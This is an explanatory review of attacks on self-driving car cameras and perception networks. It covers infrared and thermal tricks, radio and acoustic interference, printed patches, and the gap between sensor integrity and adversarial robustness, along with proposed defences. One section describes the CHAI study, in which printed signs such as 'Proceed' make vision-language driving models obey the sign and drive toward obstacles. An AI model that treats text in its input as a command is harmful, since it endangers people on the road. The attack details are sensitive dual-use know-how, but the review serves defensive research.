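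Cars already on the road would need modified cameras, so the researchers also tried a software detector for the magenta fringe that infrared light leaves around a saturated area. The detector raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images, but it found between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test. It must also be adapted to each type of sensor, because the colour of the fringe varies.

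An infrared filter has no effect on attacks with visible light, including blinding lamps and the flickering light that causes stripes. Kühr and colleagues showed this with a visible version of their own display. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every frame at all four distances, whereas red, green and yellow ones never worked at 5 metres. People can see the discs when they are lit, so this attack gets past the filter but is less secret.

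### Ghost images and tape on the lens

Reflections between the glass surfaces of a lens can form a faint second image of a bright source, called a ghost. The ghost appears on the opposite side of the picture's optical centre:

$$(x_{ghost}, y_{ghost}) = (2x_{centre} - x_{source},\; 2y_{centre} - y_{source})$$

In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with its optical centre at (960, 540), a lamp at (1500, 400) produces a ghost directly opposite, across the centre, at (420, 680). An attacker can therefore stand on one side of the road and make a false shape appear on the other. Man, Li and Gerdes used this effect in GhostImage (2020), an attack that projects light at a camera to mislead image-classification software.

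Ghosts in ordinary cameras usually take the shape of the lens's aperture, which is often a polygon. They move when the angle between the lamp and the camera changes. Sato and colleagues point out that GhostImage requires accurate, continuous aim, which is difficult with a moving car.

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "Perspective-Shift Attack", in which the attacker sticks a special tape over a camera or lidar. The tape doesn't need aiming once it is in place. Laskov (2026) stresses in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attack requires physical contact, but that both sensors are accessible from outside the car.

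The name suggests that the tape changes where objects appear to be. If it bent all incoming light by one degree, an object 50 metres away would appear about 90 centimetres to one side, roughly a quarter of a lane's width. This example only illustrates the geometry, and Laskov's short article gives no success rates. Unlike a roadside lamp, the tape would stay on the car until someone removed it.

### Heat and thermal cameras

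Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, at wavelengths of about 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation and silicon photodiodes don't respond to it, so these cameras use special lenses and sensors that measure tiny changes in temperature. A near-infrared filter on a car's ordinary camera therefore doesn't protect its thermal camera. Companies such as Zoox and Nuro have put thermal cameras in their vehicles to help detect people and animals in darkness or fog.

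In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a $20 reptile heat lamp to attack three thermal cameras. The lamp's heat is invisible and hard to feel from more than about a metre away. The researchers found ways to hide real pedestrians and to make false ones appear.

The first effect comes from equalisation, the step that converts the sensor's wide range of readings into an image with 256 shades of grey. The software normally gives more contrast to common temperatures, but in scenes with very varied temperatures it can fall back on simple scaling:

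$$I_{out} = 255 \times \frac{I - I_{min}}{I_{max} - I_{min}}$$

Suppose a scene ranges from 10°C to 40°C, with a pedestrian at 34°C in front of a wall at 26°C. If the camera maps this range linearly to pixel values from 0 to 255, the pedestrian has a value of 204 and the wall 136. Adding a lamp at 240°C widens the range and lowers these values to about 27 and 18. The difference between pedestrian and wall shrinks from 68 to 9, wherever the lamp is in the picture.

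In outdoor tests, three object detectors missed every pedestrian who crossed in front of two of the three cameras, both by day and at night. They found some pedestrians with the third camera, which uses a different equalisation method. With the cameras mounted on a car travelling at 40 km/h, all three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from the Boson camera, an automotive model.

The researchers had set the Boson to use simple scaling for the crossing tests, but an attacker would have to wait for a scene that triggers it naturally. In a collection of driving images, 19% or 32% of scenes did so, depending on the camera's settings.

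Thermal cameras regularly recalibrate to correct for drift in their pixels, and this can create false pedestrians. If a hot object stays in view during recalibration, the camera subtracts some of the object's heat as if it were an error. After the object has gone, a dark patch in the same shape remains in the image until the next calibration, which can be minutes later. The false obstacle could therefore still appear after the car has left the place where the attack happened.

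Bhupathiraju and colleagues made such patches in the shape of a person. At night, 5 to 60 seconds of exposure to the lamp caused false detections in 90% to 100% of images, depending on the camera. At 40 km/h over 500 metres, the patches still fooled the detectors in at least 92% of images from one camera, 84% from another and 55% from the Boson. But the lamp had to be 50 centimetres from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson, so the attack is most plausible when a car is waiting at a traffic light.

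The lamp can also create ghosts inside the thermal camera's lens. The camera's round aperture and special lens materials preserve the outline of the heat source, so a person-shaped source produces a person-shaped ghost. These ghosts last only while the source is in view. They triggered false detections in 61% to 100% of night images when the camera was stationary, but in 24% to 76% when it approached at 2.5 km/h. With the small lamp, the attacker had to be within about 2 metres.

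Adding an ordinary camera to a thermal one doesn't necessarily prevent these attacks. The researchers tested two detectors that combine thermal and visible images. They added the heat effects to existing thermal recordings and left the visible ones unchanged. Both detectors started with a pedestrian detection accuracy of at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equalisation attack lowered this score by 0.80 for one detector and 0.31 for the other. Ghosts produced false pedestrian detections in up to 98% of images.

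*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, notes that vehicles often give more weight to thermal detections when ordinary images lose contrast. A false thermal detection of a pedestrian could then cause emergency braking. According to the survey, attackers can also use physical heat patches, which require less knowledge of the camera's processing but more control over the scene.

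Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose changes to the camera's software. Ignoring extreme hot spots during equalisation restored pedestrian detection to 96–100% in their tests. Pausing the correction of pixels whose readings keep rising prevented the lingering patches. These changes would also help with accidental heat sources such as sunlight and vehicle exhausts.

The software counters ghosts by darkening the point opposite any very hot object. This removed every ghost in the tests, but it might also hide a real pedestrian standing opposite a hot exhaust. The researchers show that a person's body heat is too weak to trigger the darkening, but they don't report testing a pedestrian at the darkened point.

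## Electromagnetic and acoustic interference with the camera

An attacker can corrupt a camera's image without changing the light that reaches the lens. Radio waves can add voltage to the circuits while the image sensor reads out its pixels, or disturb the digital link that carries the image to the processor. Sound can shake the motion sensor in an image stabiliser, which then corrects for a movement that did not happen. Neither method needs a clear view of the lens, but the radio experiments on cameras have worked only from half a metre or less.

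### Adding charge inside the sensor

Every wire and metal track acts as a small antenna. It picks up some of the radio energy nearby, most strongly at certain resonant frequencies, and the circuit processes the resulting voltage as if it were a genuine signal.

Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, used this effect on two cameras with charge-coupled devices (CCDs). In this type of sensor, the charge from each pixel moves step by step across the chip to a single circuit, which amplifies and measures the pixels one after another. Interference can add to the signal along the way, so the brightness of a pixel becomes

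$$Y = \alpha \, (C_{light} + C_{added})$$

where $\alpha$ is the gain. The added part can't be negative. The attack can therefore brighten a pixel but not darken it, and it has no effect on a pixel that already reads the maximum.

Because the circuit measures one pixel at a time, a radio signal that changes at the same rate can alter individual pixels. With a 0.1-watt transmitter 3 centimetres away, the researchers put the banner of a security conference into an otherwise dark picture. Google's image-recognition service could read the text. But as with the flickering laser, the attacker can't tell when a frame begins, so the pattern appears in a random place and in unpredictable colours.

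Random noise was enough to disrupt barcode scanning. With suitable settings, the software normally read the barcodes in more than 99% of frames. At one of these settings, interference barely visible in the picture reduced this to 1%. Longer exposures weakened the attack because they increased the contrast between the bars and the background.

These results don't apply directly to cars, which almost always use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) sensors. Each CMOS pixel converts its own charge into a voltage, so the charge doesn't have to cross the chip before amplification. Köhler and colleagues repeated the test on two cameras with CMOS sensors, a webcam and a surveillance camera, and couldn't distort either picture from 3 centimetres away. Two cameras are a small sample, and later researchers found other ways to disturb CMOS cameras.

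### Rows lost on the way to the processor

For almost a decade, owners of phones, webcams and Raspberry Pi cameras had occasionally reported purple stripes in their pictures. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) traced the stripes to the link between the sensor and the processor. They held a magnetic probe over three points on a Raspberry Pi camera in turn, shielding the other two, and the stripes appeared only when the probe was over the cable.

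The cable uses the CSI-2 standard, which has some protection against interference. It sends each signal over a pair of wires, and the receiver subtracts one voltage from the other:

$$(V_1 + n_1) - (V_2 + n_2) = (V_1 - V_2) + (n_1 - n_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the voltages that interference adds to the two wires. Suppose a difference of +200 millivolts means 1 and −200 means 0. Interference of 500 millivolts on both wires cancels out. If one wire picks up 500 and the other only 200, the difference rises by 300 millivolts, which turns a 0 into a 1. Jiang and colleagues measured the signals with an oscilloscope and found that strong interference affected the two wires unequally.

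CSI-2 also includes error-checking codes, which the Raspberry Pi uses to find and discard damaged rows. It then writes the next good row in the vacant place and processes the picture as if nothing were missing. In one test, the raw image file shrank from 384,000 bytes to 380,928, a loss of nearly four of the picture's 480 rows.

A single lost row can change the colour of everything below it in the image. In a Bayer mosaic, rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red ones. When the rows below the lost row move up by one, the ISP treats green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green.

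A grey wall might give readings of 40 for red, 80 for green and 50 for blue. The camera multiplies these by 2, 1 and 1.6, so all three become 80 and the wall looks grey. After the shift, the camera calculates red and blue from the green reading, which raises them to 160 and 128. Green falls to about 45, so the wall looks purple.

If the link loses another row further down, the colours below it return to normal, and the purple forms a band between the two missing rows. When many rows go missing, parts of consecutive frames can appear joined in one picture.

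Jiang and colleagues produced these faults in eight off-the-shelf cameras, still in their original housings, from up to 30 centimetres away. One band could make a detector miss or mislabel an object, or report one that wasn't there. The highest success rate was 98.5% against object detectors and 80.4% against face detectors, but a success could involve any object in the picture. Hiding one particular pedestrian would be harder, and the team made only preliminary tests of such targeted attacks.

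### Coloured bands without lost data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, found a different fault in a Raspberry Pi camera with a CMOS sensor. They placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from the camera's cable and used a 3-watt amplifier. Some signals produced translucent red, green and blue bands across the picture, although the link lost no data.

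The researchers think the interference changed the pixel readings before the sensor converted them into numbers. If so, error checks on the link wouldn't detect the interference, because the link would carry the false values correctly. But they inferred this from the appearance of the bands and left the exact mechanism for later work.

They photographed 93 street scenes on a screen, with and without interference, and tested six object detectors. The table shows the share of labelled objects that each one found:

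| Detector | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv8 | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv10 | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| YOLO11 | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% |

Given the same corrupted picture, all four YOLO models lost much more than the other two. They were the smallest versions of their kind, designed for modest hardware, which may explain part of the difference.

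### Range, power and the wiring of a car

Distance is the main obstacle to using radio interference against a vehicle. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the power and distance in tests with Raspberry Pi cameras. With the antenna 5 centimetres away, the coloured bands were barely noticeable below 2 watts. At 3 watts, they disappeared at 20 centimetres.

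| Experiment | Part affected | Transmitter power | Longest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler and colleagues | Charge in a CCD sensor | 0.1 W | 50 cm at most |
| Jiang and colleagues | Link to the processor | Varied equipment | 30 cm |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Probably the pixels of a CMOS sensor | 3 W | 5 cm, the only distance reported |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Pixel values and rows from CMOS sensors | 3 W in the distance test | Less than 20 cm |

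More power would extend the range, but by the inverse-square law it would take 1,200 watts at 2 metres to match the effect of 3 watts at 10 centimetres. This is a rough estimate, since the law is inaccurate very close to an antenna, and a directional antenna would need less power. Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier attack that worked from 10 metres, but it targeted electric car charging, not a camera.

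A roadside antenna with a range of 30 centimetres would be of little use, because even if a car at 50 km/h passed close enough, it would be within range for only about 0.04 seconds, or roughly one frame. The attacker would have to hide a transmitter on the car, near the camera. Jiang and colleagues built a small one for less than $40 and suggest that someone could place one while the car is unattended.

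The wiring in a car also differs from that of a Raspberry Pi. Cars commonly use coaxial cable, in which an outer conductor shields the signal wire. None of the experiments in the table used such a cable. Some unprotected wiring may remain between the sensor and the serialiser, but an attack would have to get through the camera's housing to reach it.

A longer cable isn't necessarily easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested cables from 16 centimetres to a metre long and found the weakest effect at a metre, probably because that cable picked up their signals less efficiently. To know what works, an attacker would have to test the same camera and cable that the target car uses.

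### Shielding and error checks

A metal housing and shielded cable weaken incoming radio waves. If shielding reduces the unwanted voltage to a tenth, the attacker needs 100 times the power or has to attack from a tenth of the distance, for example 3 centimetres instead of 30.

Full shielding is difficult because light has to enter the camera. Köhler and colleagues point out that a fine metal mesh in front of the sensor would reduce image quality and give only limited protection. A closed housing also holds in heat, which makes the image noisier, and adding shields to existing cameras is expensive. Jiang and colleagues successfully attacked cameras in their original housings, so ordinary consumer packaging isn't enough to prevent interference.

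Electronic products must meet rules on electromagnetic compatibility, which require them to work despite normal interference from other devices. Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that compliant products have still proved vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The rules cover unintentional interference, whereas an attacker can choose the frequency and position that disturb a particular camera most.

The CSI-2 standard already includes error checks, so using them takes little extra work, but they help only if the receiver handles errors well. The receiver could leave a gap in place of a lost row, which would keep the colours below it correct, and warn the driving software when too many rows are missing. A car's computer may already do this. The Raspberry Pi's flaw is in how that product handles errors, and other camera links may not have it.

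Error checks and cryptographic protection of the link can't detect interference that changes pixel values before they reach the link. Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose detecting it with optically black pixels, which many sensors have under an opaque cover to measure the level of black. Light can't affect these pixels, so large variations among them suggest interference. In the experiments, the pixels' values typically varied by 1.5 units without an attack and by 40.4 during one.

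With the main sensor tested, this method missed 2.7% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 2.7% of normal ones. At 30 frames per second, it would raise a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds, so the camera would have to wait for several suspicious frames before responding. The researchers calculate that the chance of missing 30 attacked frames in a row is practically zero. This assumes that misses are independent, but an interference signal too weak to detect in one frame will probably go undetected in the next one too.

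The check took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi. Sensor manufacturers rarely give users access to the black pixels, so the team imitated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. A carmaker would need the manufacturer's help to use the real ones.

### Blur from a movement that didn't happen

Image stabilisers reduce the blur from a shaking camera. A motion sensor measures the movement, and the stabiliser shifts the lens or image sensor the opposite way, moves the whole camera, or corrects the picture in software. The motion sensor contains tiny masses that shift when the camera moves. Sound at a mass's natural frequency can make it vibrate, so the sensor registers movement even if the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that didn't happen, which blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

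Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, calculated how much blur the false readings would cause. For a false rotation around the direction of view, and for a false sideways acceleration, their formulas are

$$\beta = \omega T \qquad\qquad L = \frac{f a T^2}{2u}$$

where $\beta$ is the angle through which the picture turns and $L$ the length of the sideways smear. $T$ is the exposure time, $\omega$ the false rotation speed, $a$ the false acceleration, $f$ the focal length and $u$ the distance to the object.

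Suppose the attack makes the motion sensor report a false rotation of 60 degrees per second. During a 16-millisecond exposure at night, the picture turns by about 1 degree, which smears a point 960 pixels from the centre over about 16 pixels. With a daytime exposure of 0.2 milliseconds, the smear is only 0.2 pixels. With the 16-millisecond exposure and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a false acceleration of 10 metres per second squared smears a car 10 metres away by only about a quarter of a pixel, and more distant objects by less. The attack should therefore work best in poor light and when it imitates rotation.

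To see how blur affects object detection, Ji and colleagues added it to driving images with Photoshop and ran the YOLOv3 detector on them:

| Effect | Original result | Result after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Car, confidence 0.997 | Nothing detected |
| Creating | Nothing detected | Person, confidence 0.902 |
| Altering | Car, confidence 0.979 | Bus, confidence 0.99 |

Slight blur was enough to make the detector falsely detect a person and a bus. Hiding the car took more blur, since slight blur only lowered the detector's confidence to 0.919. These are selected examples and don't show how often each effect would occur.

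A search program looks for blur that causes detection errors, using only the detector's outputs and confidence scores. Ji and colleagues report that the attack worked against four public detectors and the one in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The attacker must also study a camera of the same model and deliver the right sound to the target camera's motion sensor. The researchers suggest using a loudspeaker at the roadside, one attached to the car, or a hacked speaker inside it.

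### A patch that works only in a blurred picture

A printed adversarial patch normally affects every susceptible camera that sees it, so the owner of a passing car might notice the problem and report it. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch that stays harmless until an attacker distorts the camera's image, so the attacker could leave it in place and choose when to activate it.

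To make the patch, the researchers first compare a clear photograph with one blurred by the chosen signal to estimate the blur kernel, which describes how a single point spreads across the picture. A training program then adjusts the patch until it misleads the network only when this blur is present. The program also uses other distortions as counterexamples so that ordinary blur doesn't activate the patch.

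The researchers disguise the patch with a meaningful picture and train it to tolerate changes in its shape and errors in the signal. It would need a lot of tolerance on a road, because the same false rotation causes 80 times as much blur with a 16-millisecond exposure as with a 0.2-millisecond one. A patch designed for one exposure time might not work after the car drives into shade. The attacker also needs the patch to be in view while the sound reaches the camera. The false-motion attack can't cause the blur if the camera has no stabiliser.

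### Whether driving cameras have stabilisers

Ji and colleagues list autonomous vehicles among the systems that use stabilisers with motion sensors, but this doesn't establish how common such stabilisers are in production cars. Carmakers have a reason to avoid stabilisers that move the lens or image sensor. Driving software calculates an object's direction from its position in the image, and moving either part changes that relationship. Software stabilisation doesn't move the lens or image sensor, but it could still respond to false motion readings.

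The fixed-focus lenses usual in vehicles also protect against the acoustic attacks on movable lenses that Kühr and colleagues describe. But without a stabiliser, vibration on a rough road can blur the picture, especially at night.

Sound may still shake a camera that has no stabiliser. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) tested one such camera, a Logitech webcam with a movable autofocus lens. The webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor while low-pitched sounds played, and the YOLO11 detector analysed the recordings. In two narrow frequency ranges, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by more than 7%.

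The detection rate in this test was the share of the detector's own results with a confidence of at least 0.5, so it doesn't directly measure how many real objects the detector missed.

Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues chose low-pitched sound because it can travel further than the ultrasound of earlier attacks, which fades quickly in air. But they fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the vibration didn't have to cross any air. The experiment therefore gives no range for the attack. A roadside speaker would also have to shake a camera firmly mounted in a car and built to withstand road vibration.

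## Sensor integrity and adversarial robustness are different properties

A car can misread a stop sign because its camera recorded the sign wrongly, or because its neural network misinterpreted an accurate picture. Sensor integrity concerns whether the camera records the scene accurately, and adversarial robustness concerns whether the network interprets the picture correctly under attack, so a car can have either property without the other.

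### The two definitions

Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to stay correct when someone alters its input within a stated limit. Researchers often apply the limit to each pixel value separately. A network $f$ is then robust on an image $x$, whose correct answer is $y$, if

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i |\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration, $\delta_i$ the change to pixel value $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the limit. A common limit is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a change people can hardly see. A pixel value of 120 could then become anything from 112 to 128. The test starts from a finished image that is assumed to show the scene correctly.

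Sensor integrity means that the image the vehicle's software receives is a faithful record of the scene, within known limits. Let $c(s)$ be the image that an ideal camera, free of flare and saturation, would make of scene $s$, and let $c'(s)$ be the image that the real camera delivers. Integrity then requires

$$|c'(s)_i - c(s)_i| \leq \tau_i \quad \text{for every pixel value } i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the error that engineers expect from noise and other known imperfections. This formula contains no network and no correct answer. A sensor-level attack changes $c'$, the function that produces the pixels, and the network may or may not give a wrong answer as a result.

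### Eight steps or 255

A saturated stripe can raise a black pixel from 0 to 255, about 32 times the usual limit of 8. Yet in a black image of 1,080 rows, a white stripe 34 rows high adds about as much total brightness as raising every pixel by 8. The robustness test covers the faint change to every pixel but not the stripe.

An attacker with a flickering lamp can change an image in far fewer ways than the robustness test allows. The test lets each of the roughly 6.2 million values in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel colour image change independently. The lamp's effect on a row depends on only one number per colour, so at most 3,240 numbers describe the whole pattern, and those for neighbouring rows can't differ much.

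A network that withstands every change of up to eight brightness levels per pixel may still fail on a single white stripe, and training a network to ignore stripes may not protect it from a faint change spread over the whole picture.

The hardware also limits which mistakes an attacker can cause. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes attacks on German and American traffic signs. The hardest change tested was making a network classify a stop sign as a speed sign, probably because the two signs look so different.

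Eight-step changes also require control over individual pixels, which makes them infeasible as physical attacks, according to *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025). They are still useful for measuring how stable a network's outputs are, but a good score doesn't show that the network can withstand a laser pointed at the lens.

### Sorting the hard cases

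The table lists the answers to three questions for each of seven cases. They describe a typical attack of each kind, since the details vary with the camera and the network.

| Case | Is the image faithful? | Does the network err? | Would a person at the scene notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, but they could still read the sign |
| Printed command | Yes | It reads the words correctly, then follows them | Yes, if they know the language |
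| Visible pattern projected onto a sign | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, while the projector is on |
| Infrared light on a sign | It records real light in a false colour | Often, if the camera has no infrared filter | No |
| Stripes from a lamp flickering on a sign | No | Often, in suitable light | Only a slightly brighter sign |
| Frame blinded by a lamp | No | It misses objects that the image no longer shows | Yes, if the light is visible |
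| Sun glare | Not in the affected area | It misses objects that the image no longer shows | Yes |

An unfiltered camera faithfully records all the light that reaches its lens, including infrared, but the resulting magenta patch is false if the image is supposed to show what a driver would see. For traffic signs, the driver's view is the better standard because road authorities chose the colours for people.

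Flickering light raises a similar difficulty. Each row of a rolling-shutter image correctly records the light during its own exposure, but the finished image shows stripes that were never on the sign.

One way to sort such cases is to ask whether a different camera in the same place would record the same thing. Any ordinary camera would record a sticker or a visible projection. A global shutter would eliminate the stripes, and an infrared filter would eliminate the magenta patch. A camera with a higher dynamic range would lose less detail to the sun.

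Some attacks make the distinction even less clear by exploiting how software resizes an image. Kühr and colleagues describe several that hide information until the image is resized. Suppose a program shrinks an image to an eighth of its width and height by keeping one pixel in 64. An attacker who controls only those pixels controls the entire small image, and a person looking at the large one might notice nothing.

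If the ISP shrinks the image, the vehicle's software receives a false image and sensor integrity has failed. If the recognition program shrinks it instead, the software receives a faithful image and then corrupts it. The attack is the same in both cases, so a carmaker has to decide where in the processing chain to check the image.

The moiré effect is another borderline case in the survey by Kühr and colleagues. When a camera records a fine, regular pattern, the pattern can interfere with the pixel grid and produce broad bands that exist on neither the object nor the sensor. An attacker can cause this with a printed pattern, as in a sticker attack, but the bands arise inside the camera.

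### A printed command that a model obeys

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can work even when the camera records a sign accurately and the model reads it correctly. The attack targets vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Some research systems use these models to choose what a vehicle does next. The attacker displays a sign with an instruction, such as "Proceed", and the model treats it as a command.

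Writing the instruction on a plain sign often wasn't enough. In one example, the driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but moved forward after the researchers changed only the sign's colours. They therefore used one program to collect promising phrases and another to search for effective combinations of words and colours. The attacker must know the system's task and standing instructions and be able to query the model, but doesn't need to know the model's internal design.

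The researchers tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a series of questions about six images, three from the front of the car and three from the rear. They digitally inserted the signs into stored images. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the attack produced the intended command in 81.8% of attempts on the images used to design the signs.

They also printed signs for a small robot car with another robot car blocking its path. The table compares the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal with and without a sign. The DriveLM figures are for new images that played no part in the design:

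| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, stored images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, stored images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

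InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, often gave the dangerous answer even without a sign, so the signs raised its rate of dangerous answers by only about 18 percentage points on the stored images. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool because it is better at reading text.

In one robot-car test, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model treated a stranger's sign as an instruction. A sharper camera would not have prevented this, and neither would training the network to ignore small pixel changes.

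People nearby could read such a sign, but it doesn't have to be in their language. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on DriveLM, as did the mixed phrase "Turn izquierda". The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* lists the researchers' proposed defences: filters that check text in images before the system responds, training that stops models from treating any text as an instruction, and a way to authenticate instructions.

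The results don't apply to every automated car. A conventional sign classifier can only choose from its list of known signs, so it can't follow written instructions. The robot-car figures also come from the model's outputs for photographs taken in different conditions, which is a less demanding test than driving through traffic.

### Can robust training solve the problem?

Adversarial training prepares a network for altered images. At each step, a program searches for the alteration within the limit that most increases the network's error, and the training then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

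$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

$\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $L$ measures its error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The method protects mainly against the alterations included in the search. With an eight-step limit, the network never trains on a white stripe.

Developers can train on realistic camera faults instead of the small pixel changes, and there is evidence that this helps. Feldman and colleagues, for example, improved their detectors by retraining them on artificial emergency lights. In their survey, Kühr and colleagues suggest that models of real sensor noise could make such training images more realistic.

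*Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for automated driving, can add natural disturbances, digital attacks and physical attacks to its driving scenarios. Before anyone puts a network in a car, a benchmark like this can reveal whether the network fails in common bad conditions.

But no training can recover information that the camera didn't record. Suppose a lamp turns the same part of two pictures completely white, and a pedestrian stands there in only one of the scenes. If the pictures are otherwise identical, then

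$$c'(s_1) = c'(s_2) \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(c'(s_1)) = f(c'(s_2))$$

The network has to give the same answer for both scenes, so it is wrong about one of them. Earlier frames or another sensor might provide the missing information. Training can also teach a network to report uncertainty, which is safer than a confident guess but still leaves the car without a view of the road.

The training images also have to match the camera. Domeke and colleagues' pulsed light darkened the images from some cameras and brightened those from others, so a network trained on one effect may not handle the other. A carmaker that changes its sensor supplier, or even its HDR settings, might have to retrain the network on new images.

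Simulated faults can also be wrong for a more basic reason. Many tests add them to finished images, after the ISP has already adjusted the tones. A typical tone curve brightens dark areas more than bright ones:

$$I = 255 \times L^{1/2.2}$$

where $L$ is the amount of light on a scale from 0 to 1. If a lamp adds 0.1 to a dark pixel at 0.1, the finished value rises from about 90 to 123. If it adds the same amount to a bright pixel at 0.8, the value rises only from about 230 to 243. A test that simply adds 33 to every finished pixel would therefore exaggerate the lamp's effect on bright areas. It would also leave out the auto-exposure loop's reaction.

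Some simulators do model parts of the camera. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) models rolling-shutter read-out for both cameras and lidars, which reproduces the distortion that occurs when a fast car moves noticeably while the sensor takes its readings. To reproduce an attacker's stripes, a simulator would also have to model light that changes from one row to the next.

The stripe-detecting network that Guo and colleagues trained made no errors in simulation but missed about a quarter of the striped signs on the road.

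### How much success survives the camera

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) distinguishes two conversions that a printed adversarial example has to survive. Printing turns the digital design into a physical object and can change its colours. The camera then turns that object back into a digital image and adds its own distortion. Attackers can prepare for both by testing a design at many simulated sizes and angles, and by avoiding colours that a printer can't reproduce.

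Several recent studies have measured how much an attack's success rate drops when a camera captures the altered images. *STROKE* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which a phone camera photographed altered images and a network on the phone classified them. The success rate of its own attack fell from 99% with the digital files to 46% with the photographs. An older attack called IMPACT fell less, from 85% to 52%, and so outperformed the newer attack on the photographs.

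How much an attack weakens when its image is printed and scanned can depend on how the attacker designed the image. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compared digital attack images with printed and scanned versions. Printing and scanning raised the network's accuracy by only 4 percentage points against an attack that used full knowledge of the network, but by 39.6 points against Square Attack, which only sends queries to the network. The study did not involve driving, but a roadside attacker is also unlikely to know the network's internals, so the Square Attack result is probably more relevant.

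*TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on models that control robots, found that patches designed only on a computer generally stop working once someone prints and photographs them. One cause is that the colours change. To correct for this, the study printed a board of reference colours, photographed it, and trained a small network to predict how each colour would look to the camera. The attack program then used the predicted colours in its designs.

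With such preparation, printed attacks can work well. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a physical success rate close to 80% for patches around the edge of a traffic sign when the attacker knows the network, although the signs were small prints on A4 paper. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches also kept high success rates after printing and in real scenes.

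Lighting also makes a large difference. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an attack on stop signs succeeded in 85.4% of cases in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. By contrast, many of the sensor-level attacks in earlier sections work best in dim light.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed patterns viewed from above, found a rate of 12.1% in simulation. Its physical test was so small that it could only put an upper bound of 13.3% on the real rate. The two results are compatible, but according to the paper, they should not be treated as evidence for or against a gap between simulated and physical results.

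A printed patch has to keep working after the camera captures it. A sensor-level attack depends on how the camera itself behaves, so a digital test of the attack tests it only on a simulated camera. In the coffee-mug experiment by Sayles and colleagues, success fell from 99% in simulation to between 72% and 84% in real photographs. That drop is smaller than in the phone test of printed images, but the researchers had designed the stripes for the phone they used.

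### Attacks on cars that people can buy

A photograph that fools a research network may not fool a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Later tests on more cars suggest that such attacks aren't widely effective.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sticker attacks on four car models from popular US brands. The stickers were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The researchers first tested their reproductions of three attacks on the networks used in the original studies. The success rates were 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, similar to or higher than the published rates, so poor reproduction is unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

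The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack design. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar research networks. But some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, so the low average doesn't show that an individual car model is safe from them.

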